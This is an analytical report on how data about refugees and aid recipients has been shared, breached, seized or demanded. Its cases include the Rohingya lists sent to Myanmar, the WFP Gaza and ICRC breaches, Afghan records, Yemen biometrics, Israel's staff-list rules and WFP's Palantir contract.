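Bangladesh sent its lists in six batches between 2018 and 2020, and Myanmar is still working through them. Reports of its progress are confusing because officials use "verified" in two ways. In July 2019, Myanmar's foreign ministry said it had verified 18,629 of the 22,432 people on the second list (Nay Yaung Min, 2019, *Myanmar verified 18,629 displaced persons submitted by Bangladesh, MoFA says*). A month later, a government spokesman said Myanmar had offered to accept 3,450 people from that list, Myanmar Digital News reported. The larger figure seems to include everyone officials had checked, whatever they concluded.

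The number of Rohingya refugees Myanmar has verified for return has grown quickly since 2021. After talks in Bangkok in April 2025, Bangladesh said that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 as eligible (Paul, *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingya refugees eligible for return, says Bangladesh*). The June 2026 figure, which Bangladesh's foreign minister gave to Parliament, was 283,000 (The New Nation, *Myanmar recognises 283,000 Rohingyas*). Myanmar has since said that it has verified more than 300,000 (ABC News, *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation*, 2026).

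| Date | Names sent | Names checked | Accepted as former residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | At least 830,000 | Not given | About 42,000 |
| April 2025 | About 800,000 | Not given | 180,000 |
| June 2026 | 829,036 | 393,503 | 283,086 |
| 31 July 2026 | 828,824 | 426,545 | 308,797 |

Some reports give the last figure as 308,975, including Bernama's *Myanmar Confirms Nearly 309,000 Rohingya Eligible For Return Once Rakhine Security Improves* (2026). This looks like a slip in copying the digits, because only 308,797 fits the other numbers in Myanmar's statement:

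- 308,797 former residents + 113,507 people it could not verify + 4,241 alleged terrorists = 426,545 people checked

Myanmar had therefore accepted 72% of the people it had checked, but only 37% of everyone on the lists. It had not finished checking the other 402,279. Acceptance also does not mean that a person can go home now. Myanmar says it will receive former residents only when Rakhine becomes more stable. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group at war with the military, controls much of the state.

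### Evidence of a right and means of persecution

The Rohingya have an unusually strong reason to want official proof of where they come from, because Myanmar does not recognise them as one of its ethnic groups and effectively denies them citizenship under a 1982 law. In its August 2026 statement, Myanmar's foreign ministry called them "Bengalis" and rejected the claim that everyone in the camps came from Myanmar, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Myanmar disputes over 1m Rohingya figure, rejects refugees' origin claims* (2026). Most no longer have papers to prove that they did. UNHCR argues that a record of their former homes protects their right to return, which does not expire. The ministry's statement gives this argument some support, because the ministry accepted that more than 300,000 of these people used to live in Rakhine, even though it denied that the Rohingya identity had ever existed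 in Myanmar.

A detail that proves a person's identity to a fair official also identifies that person to a hostile one:

| Detail | How it can help a refugee | How a hostile state could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Village and address | Proves former residence and supports a claim to land | To find relatives who stayed behind |
| Parents and family | Matches old household records and helps to keep families together | To put pressure on relatives |
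| Photograph | Shows that the claimant is the person in an older record | To search for a face among pictures of suspects |
| Thumbprint | Proves identity when papers are lost | To recognise someone who returns under another name |

The uses in the last column are plausible but undocumented. However, Myanmar has openly used the lists to look for suspects. The spokesman said in 2019 that officials had searched them for "imposters and possible members of terrorist groups" as well as for former residents. In January 2018, according to The Daily Observer, state newspapers had printed the names and photos of alleged members of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), an armed group whose attacks preceded the 2017 crackdown. One refugee told Human Rights Watch that Myanmar had named him as an ARSA suspect and also verified him for return. He feared this was a trap to bring him back and arrest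 him.

Myanmar's statement does not explain how officials chose the 4,241 alleged terrorists. Even if they acted in good faith, software that wrongly matched one innocent person in 1,000 to a picture of a suspect would flag about 427 people among the 426,545 checked. Refugees in Bangladesh have no obvious way to contest such a match.

Acceptance also carries risks. Returnees would have to register for National Verification Cards, which many Rohingya reject because they think the cards undermine their claim to citizenship. A draft agreement between the UN and Myanmar promised identity documents and a "clear and voluntary pathway to citizenship to those eligible", according to Radio Free Asia's *Draft MoU Details Principles For Return of Rohingya Refugees to Myanmar*. This wording does not specify who would be eligible. Human Rights Watch also describes reception centres and transit camps behind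 barbed wire, on land that includes burned villages. Ren and colleagues saw a transit camp appear at one such village in radar images.

The right to return explains why UNHCR kept records of people's former homes, but it doesn't by itself explain why Myanmar needed the records in 2018. They would be evidence even if they stayed in Bangladesh, and UNHCR could have waited to allow the transfer of a family's records until the family decided to return. The best argument for sending them early is that Myanmar checks them slowly. After eight years it has checked about half the names, so families who waited for peace might then wait years more for a decision. This delay is a better reason to send names and villages than to send thumbprints. Early transfer also let Myanmar's government rule on claims against itself, and it can now cite its own failure to verify 113,507 people as grounds for keeping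 them out.

The government that holds the data has also changed. When Bangladesh sent its lists, Myanmar had an elected government, although the army had carried out the 2017 campaign while that government was in office. The army seized full power in February 2021, and the military-backed government that followed still uses the same lists to make decisions. One refugee said he had assumed that UNHCR would share the data only when safe returns were possible. He said he was more worried now that the military was in charge.

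### Returns and harm so far

No forced return has been traced to the lists. Myanmar prepared to receive refugees on 23 January and 15 November 2018 and on 22 August 2019, but by its own account nobody came. Before the later attempts, UNHCR interviewed refugees whom Myanmar had accepted for return, and almost all said they did not want to go. This supports UNHCR's claim that its participation helped keep returns voluntary. Bangladesh did not force anyone back, but in November 2018 an aid worker saw camp leaders try, without success, to round people up and put them on buses.

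Earlier returns gave good reason to fear worse. Myanmar says it received 186,968 people from Bangladesh in 1978–1979 and another 236,495 between 1992 and 2005. Human Rights Watch describes the 1978 and 1992–1997 returns as forced and says UNHCR tacitly condoned them. In November 2026, Bangladesh was still urging Myanmar to make safe returns possible, according to NewsNext's *Myanmar must ensure safe Rohingya return* (2026).

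The lists caused some harm. The people who left their homes and hid did so because they learned that their names were on the lists, and for 12 of them, the listing can be traced to the joint registration. The evidence is the testimony of a few people, and the harm was much less severe than deportation or arrest. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch in 2021 that its staff in both countries had looked for harm to refugees or their families and found none. It evidently did not count the hiding, or did not think that the data had caused it.

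For most people on the lists, there is evidence of exposure but no proof of harm. No published account connects the data to an arrest, an attack or pressure on relatives in Rakhine. Such a link would be hard to find because a family questioned about a son in Cox's Bazar might never learn how the police knew he was there.

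## Breaches, leaks and seizures of databases

Bangladesh deliberately sent the Rohingya lists to Myanmar, but outsiders can also obtain registers without permission. On 14 May 2026, intruders broke into the World Food Programme (WFP)'s Self-Registration Application, an online portal where people in Gaza sign up for food and cash, and accessed data on about 600,000 households. WFP told the people affected on 31 May by Telegram message.

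Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the exposed data included names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations down to the neighbourhood. A World Food Programme (WFP) spokesperson told The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that covers aid, that the agency took "immediate action" to shut down the platform and contain the intrusion. The spokesperson said the breach was limited to this application, which WFP uses only in Palestine. WFP has not explained how the intruders got in.

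It has not given the number of people affected either. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a statement by digital rights groups and academics, puts the number of people registered through the application at more than 2 million. If the 600,000 households made up the whole register, they would be small:

- 2,000,000 people ÷ 600,000 households ≈ 3.3 people per household

Gaza's households averaged more than five members before the war, so the register may list split families separately or contain duplicates. But unless the exposed households were unusually small even for this register, they must include most of the people registered, and so most of Gaza's population.

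The application asks for much more than WFP listed in its notice, including dates of birth, family members' ID numbers, pregnancies, disabilities and the date of the latest move. WFP has not said whether the intruders saw these details. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by a Palestinian digital rights group, asked the agency to explain what "location data" meant, since the danger to a family depends partly on how exact the location is.

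### Warnings before the breach

The New Humanitarian reported that an independent expert had warned WFP of weaknesses in the application two days before the breach. According to Access Now's summary of the report, the warning reached headquarters on the day of the breach, staff heard that the problem had been solved, and the intrusion went unnoticed for another day or two. 7amleh attributes the warning to WFP's own staff. The two versions could both be true if staff passed on the expert's findings, but only a published timeline from WFP could show whether they did.

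WFP's auditors had also found wider problems with its security, described in two reports to its Executive Board dated 27 April 2026, less than three weeks before the breach. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) rates network security "major improvement needed", the worst result among the 2025 information technology audits. WFP's *Annual report of the Independent Oversight Advisory Committee* (2026) notes that most unresolved audit actions were at headquarters, in areas that included IT security. Neither report connects these problems to the Gaza application, which was not the subject of any of the year's four IT audits. The reports show that WFP was behind on security while its budget was shrinking, but not how the intruders got in.

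WFP said it knew of no "misuse or exploitation" of the stolen data. This is weak reassurance because The New Humanitarian reported that WFP had not carried out a risk assessment by 31 May.

The June reports did not name an attacker. Access Now warned that Israel's military uses this kind of data for targeting, but did not accuse Israel of the breach. Skau (2026), in *Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director*, told WFP's Executive Board on 23 June that the cyberattack had partly prompted a trip to Jerusalem and was "being managed as well as it can be". Skau then called it a reminder that international humanitarian law was being breached on many fronts. That law mainly binds the parties to a war, so the remark could reflect a suspicion that one of them was responsible, but Skau gave no evidence and blamed nobody. The trip is weak evidence of such a suspicion, since UN agencies run much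 of their Palestinian work from Jerusalem.

### The attack on the Red Cross

More is known about an earlier attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because the ICRC published much of what its investigators found. The attacked servers held data for Restoring Family Links, a programme that traces missing people and reunites families. The attack exposed the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and their relatives. ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) reports that the data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies.

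The intruders entered on 9 November 2021 through a flaw in a login system. The US cybersecurity agency had issued an alert about the flaw in September, and a fix existed, but the ICRC had not installed it in time. The intruders posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read the encrypted data because a system has to decrypt records for authorized users. A security company working for the ICRC noticed something odd after new monitoring software was installed on the servers, and the ICRC confirmed the break-in on 18 January 2022. The intruders had had access for 70 days, which the ICRC compared with an industry average of 212 days to discover a breach.

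ICRC (2022) says it must presume that the intruders copied the data. The intruders deleted nothing, and as of June 2022 the ICRC did not know of the data being published or sold. But the attack immediately harmed the programme, because the ICRC had to shut down the systems behind it. At the time, the Red Cross and Red Crescent were reuniting an average of 12 missing people with their families every day. The systems later went back online.

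### Skill is not proof of a state

The ICRC called the attack sophisticated and targeted because the intruders used hacking tools that are not publicly available and disguised their programs well enough to get most of them past its anti-malware software. It also cited code that the intruders had written to run only on the targeted servers, identified by each machine's unique hardware address. This code is the best evidence that they had not found the ICRC by chance while scanning the internet for an unpatched system.

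The attackers' choice of tools is weaker evidence of who they were. The ICRC associated the tools mainly with "advanced persistent threat" groups, skilled intruders who stay hidden for a long time. Such groups are typically states or work for states, but the ICRC noted that the term now sometimes covers others too. The Soufan Center, a US security research organisation, concluded in *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022) that the attacker was "potentially a state or state-sponsored group". That suspicion is reasonable because nobody demanded a ransom, which makes ordinary extortion less likely, and because a list of detainees and missing people could interest a government that wanted to find its opponents. But the evidence does not identify a particular state or rule out a skilled group working for itself or a private client. The ICRC said it could not determine who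 was responsible or why they had done it, and refused to speculate.

The ICRC has good evidence of how its attackers worked but has not identified them. For the Gaza breach, there is no public evidence of the attackers' methods, so outsiders cannot even use the attackers' skill to infer who they might have been. Both breaches are known to have exposed data, but there is no documented misuse of that data against the people in it.

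Other breaches may have gone unreported. Zara Rahman of The Engine Room, a non-profit that works on technology and data, pointed out that the ICRC had better security than most aid organisations. Rahman said that if the ICRC could be breached, other organisations could have been breached without anyone knowing.

### Two Afghan databases

Records from Afghanistan give some idea of how a hostile state might use such data, though neither of the two main cases involved an aid agency's database.

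When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured biometric equipment and government computer systems that the United States had helped to build. Early reports focused on handheld scanners the US military had left behind. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori argued in MIT Technology Review that month that the former government's databases were a greater danger. The payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records, which included the names of each recruit's father, grandfather and the elders who had vouched for him. These records could be used to trace recruits' relatives, whereas a scanner can only check someone who is present.

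The evidence of reprisals is strong. In November 2021, Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in four provinces, and reported that the Taliban had used employment records left by the old government to find people. The UN mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and security personnel by mid-2023. The Taliban had announced a general amnesty and denied that revenge was their policy.

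The role of biometrics is less certain. A former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had scanned his irises and taken his fingerprints in detention. This suggests that they wanted to check identities biometrically, but it doesn't show that a match led to anyone's death. The Taliban could also learn where people had worked from informers, surrendered soldiers and neighbours. Of the cases in this section, the employment records come closest to documented harm from captured data.

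In the second case, a British defence official in London emailed a spreadsheet outside the government in February 2022, apparently believing that it held about 150 names. It contained details of about 18,700 people who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces, and in some cases details of their relatives. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. The government then obtained a court order that barred the press from reporting even the order's existence, and set up a secret relocation scheme. The public learned of both in July 2025, when a judge lifted the order.

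The effect of this leak is disputed. A government-commissioned review by Paul Rimmer, a former defence intelligence official, found in 2025 that being on the list was highly unlikely to make someone a target by itself, partly because the Taliban already had plenty of other information on former officials and soldiers. But in a survey submitted to a parliamentary inquiry later that year, 49 affected Afghans said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak. People in hiding may know about threats that an official review would miss, but they usually can't know how the killers chose their victims. People who have lost someone may also be more likely to answer such a survey. The survey is a good reason to investigate individual deaths, but it does not prove that the leak caused them.

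| | WFP, Gaza | Red Cross | Afghan state systems | British relocation list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, ID and phone numbers, locations | Names, locations, contact details | Biometrics, jobs, family and elders' names | Names, contact details, some family details |
| People affected | About 600,000 households | More than 515,000 people | About 500,000 payroll records; total unknown | About 18,700 applicants, plus relatives |
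| Delay in notice | 17 days after the breach | Public notice 71 days after entry, one day after confirmation | No general notice known | About 3 years 5 months after the leak, 23 months after discovery |
| Suspected actor | None named in June 2026 | Unknown; some analysts suspect a state | Taliban, who seized the systems | None; an official sent it by mistake |
| Proven harm | None from use of the data | Family tracing disrupted; none known from use of the data | Reprisals using employment records reported; role of biometrics unproven | Deaths alleged; link disputed |

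### When to tell people

The British government chose the long delay, arguing that publicity could alert the Taliban to the list and prompt them to look for it. This is a serious argument while the people who would misuse a file may not have it or know that it exists, but it weakens with time because people who have not been told cannot hide, change their phone numbers or warn their relatives. It would be a poor argument for keeping quiet about the Gaza breach, because whoever broke into the application already knew what they had found.

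7amleh measured WFP's 17 days against a benchmark of 72 hours. That figure is best known from European Union law, where it is the deadline for an organisation to tell its data protection regulator about a breach after discovering it. Organisations must also tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, but the law sets no fixed number of hours for this. WFP is also a UN body with legal immunities, so no national regulator can enforce such a deadline against it. The criticism still stands despite the inexact comparison, because if WFP discovered the breach within two days, as reported, it waited about two weeks to warn people in a war zone.

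The ICRC announced its breach the day after confirming it, then spent months contacting people individually. Staff and national societies used phone calls, letters and hotlines, and sometimes travelled to remote communities. They assessed the risk in each case, since a letter about a missing relative could expose someone who was hiding. In June 2022 they were still looking for some of the people affected, especially migrants. The ICRC chose not to say which countries or groups were in the data, because others could have used that information to work out whom to look for.

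A fast public warning lets people take precautions even if the agency can't reach them directly, while a slower private one can explain which of their details were exposed. WFP's Telegram message probably reached many people quickly, but it couldn't reach someone whose phone was lost or had no power.

### From a place to a name

A stolen register is particularly dangerous when combined with a map, because it adds the names that satellite images lack. If the register shows which camp a family is staying in, anyone who has both can link a named person to a location.

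Take a population of 2 million and a camp of 5,000 people. Someone looking for one person would have to search the whole population, but a register that gives the person's camp narrows the search:

- 2,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400

The area to search now holds one four-hundredth of the population. The register still doesn't show which tent to look in, and the family may have moved since registering. A list of relatives can make up for an outdated address, because a person who has left may still have a parent or a brother in the camp. Names, ID numbers and family ties stay useful for years after an address is out of date.

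A damage map shows which houses are in ruins, and a register with old addresses could show who used to live in them and where they went. An aid agency could use this information to help with rebuilding and property claims, but a government that wanted to stop a community from returning could use it to find the owners.

How much a hostile state would gain from a breach depends on what it already has. Israel controls the population registry behind Gaza's ID numbers, so a list of names and ID numbers would add little to what it knows. Self-reported recent locations and current phone numbers could be new to it. A criminal gang or a foreign government without access to the registry would gain much more. This is a reason not to judge the Gaza breach only by what Israel might have gained, especially when the intruder is unknown.

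### Protections since the attacks

Before bringing its family-tracing systems back online, the ICRC added two-factor login and better intrusion detection, and hired outsiders to try to break in. These measures address the weaknesses the attack revealed, although installing the missing security patch promptly might have stopped this particular entry. The ICRC had already divided its network into separate parts, and it credits this separation with keeping the intruders out of its other servers.

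WFP's critics want agencies to change what data they collect as well as how they protect it. Access Now called for the Gaza application to stay offline until WFP had assessed the risks, and for independent security audits and firm dates for deleting data. Digital rights groups had long pressed WFP on data protection, notably over its contract with the US data company Palantir. Access Now also insisted that none of these conditions should delay aid. That may be hard to achieve, because WFP has used the application to find the households most in need, and replacing it could mean longer queues at registration points in Gaza, where queuing has been dangerous. Collecting less data would avoid some of this conflict, because an agency needs to know where a family can pick up food more than it needs a record of everywhere the family has lived since the war began.

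The ICRC has also proposed a digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal that mark hospitals and ambulances in war. It set out the idea in a 2022 report, after working with universities and other technical partners. A server would carry a software-readable signal showing that the laws of war protect it. In one design, a trusted authority signs a digital certificate for an organisation, which then signs emblems for its own servers. Anyone can check the signatures, so a forger cannot simply copy the emblem onto a military system. Attackers must also be able to check for the emblem without the server's owner noticing, because they would not check if they feared revealing themselves. In 2024, an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies encouraged further work on the idea.

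The digital emblem could prevent accidents, such as a military cyber unit disabling a hospital's server because it looks like any other machine on the network. It would do much less to prevent theft. The 2021 intruders had written code for specific ICRC servers, so they probably knew whose machines they were attacking even without a marker. A marker might also help other thieves find valuable data. The law is less settled on secretly copying data than on destroying it. The red cross is reserved mainly for medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, so a WFP food register would not normally qualify for its digital version.

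## Data obtained by demand, by contract or as a condition of aid

A government can ask an agency for its data instead of breaking into a server. It can also refuse to let the agency work until it hands over its records, or go to the company that runs the agency's software. People may also have to give up their data to get food. UNHCR shared the Rohingya register with Bangladesh under a formal agreement. The cases below are less clear-cut, because the agency refused, the terms are secret or nobody has shown where the data went.

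### Fingerprints for food in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement, have held Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014 and govern most of the country's people. Few states recognise them as a government, but aid agencies cannot work in the north without their permission. In December 2018 WFP accused them of letting food aid be stolen. Its checks had shown that many people registered in Sanaa were not getting their rations, and that a local partner tied to the Houthi-run education ministry was committing fraud.

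WFP wanted to register recipients by fingerprint, iris or face, as it was already doing in areas held by the recognised government. Biometric checks stop one person from collecting aid under several names, and they expose invented names because there is no one to scan. The Houthis objected to WFP's insistence on controlling the data, which they said broke Yemeni law. They also presented foreign control of Yemenis' biometrics as a security threat. WFP had announced a deal with the data company Palantir four months before the dispute peaked, which probably made it harder to argue that its records were safe from foreign governments.

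On 20 June 2019 WFP suspended part of its food aid in Sanaa, which affected 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. In August the two sides announced a deal that included biometric registration, and deliveries resumed.

Each side had reason to distrust the other with the register. A copy would have shown the Houthis, who jail their critics, where people lived and who their relatives were. WFP wanted the register largely because it suspected people linked to the Houthis of stealing food, so leaving the lists to Houthi officials would have defeated the purpose. The dispute is good evidence that a governing power wanted control of biometric aid data, but it does not show that the Houthis obtained any.

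Registration in the north then moved slowly. In December 2023 WFP paused general food distribution there, partly for lack of money and partly because a year of talks had not produced agreement on cutting recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. Houthi forces had detained dozens of UN staff since 2024, and in October 2025 they took phones, computers and servers from a UN compound in Sanaa, the Associated Press reported. The contents of the servers are not publicly known, so the seizure is at most a documented exposure of data. In January 2026 news agencies reported that WFP would end its work in the north and dismiss its 365 remaining staff there. WFP's inspector general credited Yemen in April 2026 with progress on nationwide registration reforms, but by then the agency had little work left in the north to which they could apply.

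### Israel's demand for staff lists

Under rules that took effect in March 2025, Israel required international aid groups working in Gaza and the West Bank to register again with a committee led by its diaspora ministry, and to submit the names and identity details of their staff, including Palestinians. Israel says it needs the lists to keep members of Hamas and other armed groups out of aid work. It accused Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, of having employed two such people. MSF said it would never knowingly do so.

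The aid groups replied that a list could endanger their staff in a war that had already killed hundreds of aid workers. Those based in Europe added that data protection law limits what they may send to a foreign government. They proposed alternatives, such as having an independent body check staff against sanctions lists.

At the end of 2025 Israel announced that 37 groups had failed to meet the rules and would have to stop work by 1 March 2026. In January MSF offered, as an exceptional measure, to share some names if Israel agreed to limits on their use. It withdrew the offer within about a week because it had not received the assurances it wanted, and Israel then ordered it to leave Gaza. On 27 February, after 17 organisations petitioned, Israel's Supreme Court temporarily froze the closures. The order let the groups keep working but did not decide whether Israel could demand the lists.

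States have a legitimate interest in knowing who works in a war zone, and they commonly vet staff for this reason. But the same rules let Israel refuse a group that has supported a boycott of Israel or the prosecution of its soldiers abroad. Neither ground is relevant to whether a staff member belongs to Hamas, so security cannot be the system's only purpose, and the groups had reason to worry about how else Israel might use the lists.

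Israel already has the population registry, so the new information in a staff list is who each person works for. An official could use that to refuse someone a travel permit, question them about their employer's work or put pressure on a relative.

For years before the new rules, UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had given Israel lists of its staff. An independent review led by Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, reported in 2024 that Israel had raised no concerns based on those lists since 2011. Israel nevertheless accused UNRWA that year of employing many members of armed groups, and later banned it from operating on territory Israel regards as its own. Handing over names did not protect UNRWA from the accusation that the new rules are supposed to prevent. The review did not report that Israel had used the lists to harm anyone.

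### What Palantir's software handles for WFP

A supplier can expose an agency's data without anyone demanding the data from the agency. The supplier's engineers may see the data while maintaining the software, the contract may let the company reuse the data, or a court in its home country may order it to hand them over. Palantir is a particularly sensitive choice of supplier because its other customers include armies and intelligence services. *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War* (Patel and Bennett, 2026) points out that Palantir's Maven system analyses battlefield data for the US military and identifies potential targets.

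WFP began with a pilot in 2017 to support Optimus, a tool that compares the nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost of different foods. When WFP announced the full partnership in 2019, it said Optimus had already saved more than $30 million and had cut the cost of a food basket in Iraq by over 10% through small changes such as swapping one product for a similar one. WFP's own figures explain why an agency short of money would want the software.

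The 2019 deal was worth a reported $45 million over five years (Common Dreams, 2019). It gave WFP the use of Foundry, Palantir's platform for joining data from separate databases, on which WFP built its Digital Operations and Transformation System (DOTS). Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, describes DOTS as embedded in most of WFP's logistics. According to the letter, the supply-chain data include the type of food, its route, obstacles on the way, the transporter and the place of distribution. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* adds that the system holds data on partners and suppliers, and on aid recipients "in aggregate form", meaning as totals rather than individual records.

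WFP has consistently said that personal data stay out of the Palantir software. In 2019 it said that Palantir would have no access to its data and that WFP would keep full control. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) disputed this. More recently, Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, told a UN committee that "there is no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information" in the software. WFP repeated this in a letter to its staff.

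In June 2026, the campaign group Tech for Bad found a possible contradiction between WFP's denial and one of the agency's own documents. The document lists DOTS among the main applications used in the "SCOPE ecosystem", for "data reconciliation". SCOPE is WFP's separate system for registering aid recipients. Reconciliation means checking that two sets of records agree, for example that the rations which left a warehouse match the rations people collected. This can be done with totals alone, without names. If 4,000 rations went out and SCOPE recorded 3,700 collections, 300 are missing. The document and the denial can therefore both be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are because WFP has not published a description of what passes between the two systems.

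Pressure to join the systems more closely is likely to grow. WFP is introducing a version of SCOPE that tracks food from the warehouse to the recipient. By mid-2025 it was in use in Ethiopia and due to reach 17 other country offices. WFP's inspector general wants it better integrated with other systems, because poor connections have caused data errors, including errors in locations. This is sensible advice for catching fraud, but every new connection makes it harder to keep personal data separate.

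### What totals can reveal

Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN’s World Food Programme are partnering* argues that even data without names could help someone to follow the movements of a population. Food deliveries show how. Suppose that each person at a site gets 15 kilograms of food a month and that the site receives 75 tonnes:

- people served = 75,000 kg ÷ 15 kg = 5,000

If deliveries fall to 45 tonnes the next month, the same calculation gives 3,000 people. Either 2,000 people have left or the agency has run short and cut the ration, and only someone with the ration records can tell which. Someone with both the delivery and ration records could follow a displaced population from month to month without satellite images or phone data. The Global Digital Justice Forum warns that such records could also help a government or army to control civilians' access to food, since they show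 which roads the food depends on. It also states in its letter that there is no proof that this has happened.

### The audit and the renewal

In a leaked August 2025 report, quoted in the open letter, WFP's internal auditors found that the main privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began. They rated these failures "high priority" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy".

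WFP's published summary of its 2025 audits is much milder. It describes an audit of data platforms which found that DOTS needed better governance, that SCOPE needed privacy risk assessments and that WFP had not finished defining which uses of personal data count as high-risk. The overall rating was "some improvement needed", the second best of four. This is probably the leaked audit, since the subject and year match. The two descriptions are compatible, because an audit can find serious problems in one system and still give the whole area a moderate rating. But a WFP board member who read only the summary would not have learned that WFP had no plan for leaving Palantir.

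According to the open letter, a legal review in 2020 flagged wording in the contract that allowed Palantir to "utilise data for performance improvement". That might mean only using error logs to fix bugs, or it might let the company improve products it sells to armies. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which. WFP's auditors had also found in 2019 that the agency had no complete list of the outside companies it dealt with and no working programme to check their privacy and security, according to a later WFP document.

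WFP has since reportedly renewed the deal for five years, although accounts of the date differ. The open letter of September 2026 puts the renewal in July. But Tech for Bad's *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), a petition from 11 August, cites a France 24 and PassBlue investigation that reported the contract was still being finalised and WFP would sign it that month. Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (2026) described the renewal on 10 August as still in preparation. *Drop Palantir* (2026), a mid-October notice from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), still called the deal "reportedly" renewed.

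None of this is a documented transfer of aid recipients' data to Palantir or to any government, and WFP denies that the Gaza breach was connected to Palantir's software. The audit does document WFP's dependence on Palantir. An agency that has built its logistics on one company's platform has to rebuild them to leave, which can take years, and until then it is poorly placed to refuse new contract terms. The risk is greatest if the company's interests or its government's policy change, which WFP can neither predict nor prevent.

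Patel and Bennett make the same distinction. They write that the partnership does not prove WFP's staff were secretly helping to select targets, and they propose contract terms to reduce the risk. A supplier would have to disclose its military and intelligence business, delete the data after a set time and admit independent auditors, and it could not reuse the data for security work. The agency would keep its data in standard formats so that it could move them to another supplier. These terms would address careless or commercial reuse but would do less against a court order, which normally overrides a private contract.

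### Identity checks at aid sites in Gaza

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a private organisation backed by the US and Israeli governments, gave out food in Gaza from May to November 2025. It worked outside the UN's system, with armed American contractors at its sites. UN investigators documented hundreds of deaths near the sites. Southey's *The Cost of Aid* describes a pilot, begun in August, in which people could reserve a food parcel online. To do so, they had to open an account with personal details and photo identification.

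| Practice | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Online reservations with photo identification | Confirmed | GHF ran the pilot publicly |
| Facial recognition at the sites | Reported | Contractors' accounts to the Associated Press in July 2025 |
| Gathering intelligence at the sites | Reported and denied | GHF's contractor Safe Reach Solutions denied it; Israel's army denied running screening systems there |
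| Use of the data to choose targets | Unproven | No published case |

GHF presented reservations as a way to help people who lose out when food goes to whoever arrives first. Old or injured people do have little chance in a rush for boxes, and a crowd at these sites could be deadly. But a reservation is voluntary only if people can do without one. If a site has 1,000 parcels and sets aside 400 for people with accounts, everyone else competes for the other 600. Southey argues that the pilot created two tiers, in which people who did not share their data risked going without food.

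The reports of facial recognition are more serious and less certain. A contractor told the Associated Press that software could show the name and age of a known person who appeared on camera, and that Israeli soldiers watched the footage alongside American analysts. If this is accurate, the system could identify people who came for food even if they had not enrolled or agreed to anything. The account comes from insiders who had seen the equipment, but they spoke anonymously, and the companies and the army dispute what the system was for.

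Israel's military has used AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza, and these systems need a steady supply of personal data. Southey's main warning is that if data from aid sites reached them, people could be detained or killed because of information they had given to get food. Southey offers no evidence that this happened. The misuse is plausible and better supported than most, because the reported control room would have put a party to the war in the same place as the data.

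### Legal protection against disclosure

UN agencies have the strongest formal protection. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes their archives "inviolable wherever located" and protects their property from search and confiscation, whoever holds it. A government that has joined the Convention may not seize a WFP server, and WFP may refuse a court order for its files. The protection should also cover WFP's records on a supplier's machines. In practice, however, an American court could order the supplier to produce data it controls, even data stored abroad, and could in some cases forbid it to tell WFP, which would then be unable to claim immunity.

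If the UN and a member state cannot settle a dispute over these immunities, the Convention sends it to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept, but nobody can force a state to comply. In October 2025 the court advised that Israel must respect the UN's immunities and facilitate its relief work in the Palestinian territories, and Israel rejected the opinion. Immunity also did not stop the Houthis, who are not a recognised state, from detaining UN employees. Another drawback is that immunity limits public scrutiny of the UN. The Global Digital Justice Forum notes that the UN is exempt from the freedom of information laws that have forced governments to publish some of their contracts with Palantir.

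The ICRC relies on confidentiality, because governments would not let it visit prisoners if its staff later testified about what they saw. International courts respect this confidentiality. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC interpreter could not give evidence, and the rules of the International Criminal Court treat ICRC information as privileged. Many governments have also granted the organisation immunities by treaty. The privilege does little to stop an intruder who steals data instead of demanding it through a court. It also does not automatically cover the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which work under their own countries' laws and which supplied the data exposed in the 2021 attack.

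Local aid groups usually have no immunity. Police with a warrant can take their computers, and a director who refuses may go to prison. Foreign staff can often leave the country, but local staff and their families have to live with the consequences. UN agencies rely on these groups to register people and hand out food, so the groups may hold much of the same data as the agencies with far less legal protection. An internal audit by WFP (2023) found that its partners kept recipients' data in a mixture of databases, spreadsheets and paper records, which left the data exposed. WFP's guidelines treat all such data as strictly confidential, but an agreement between WFP and a partner does not bind the police.

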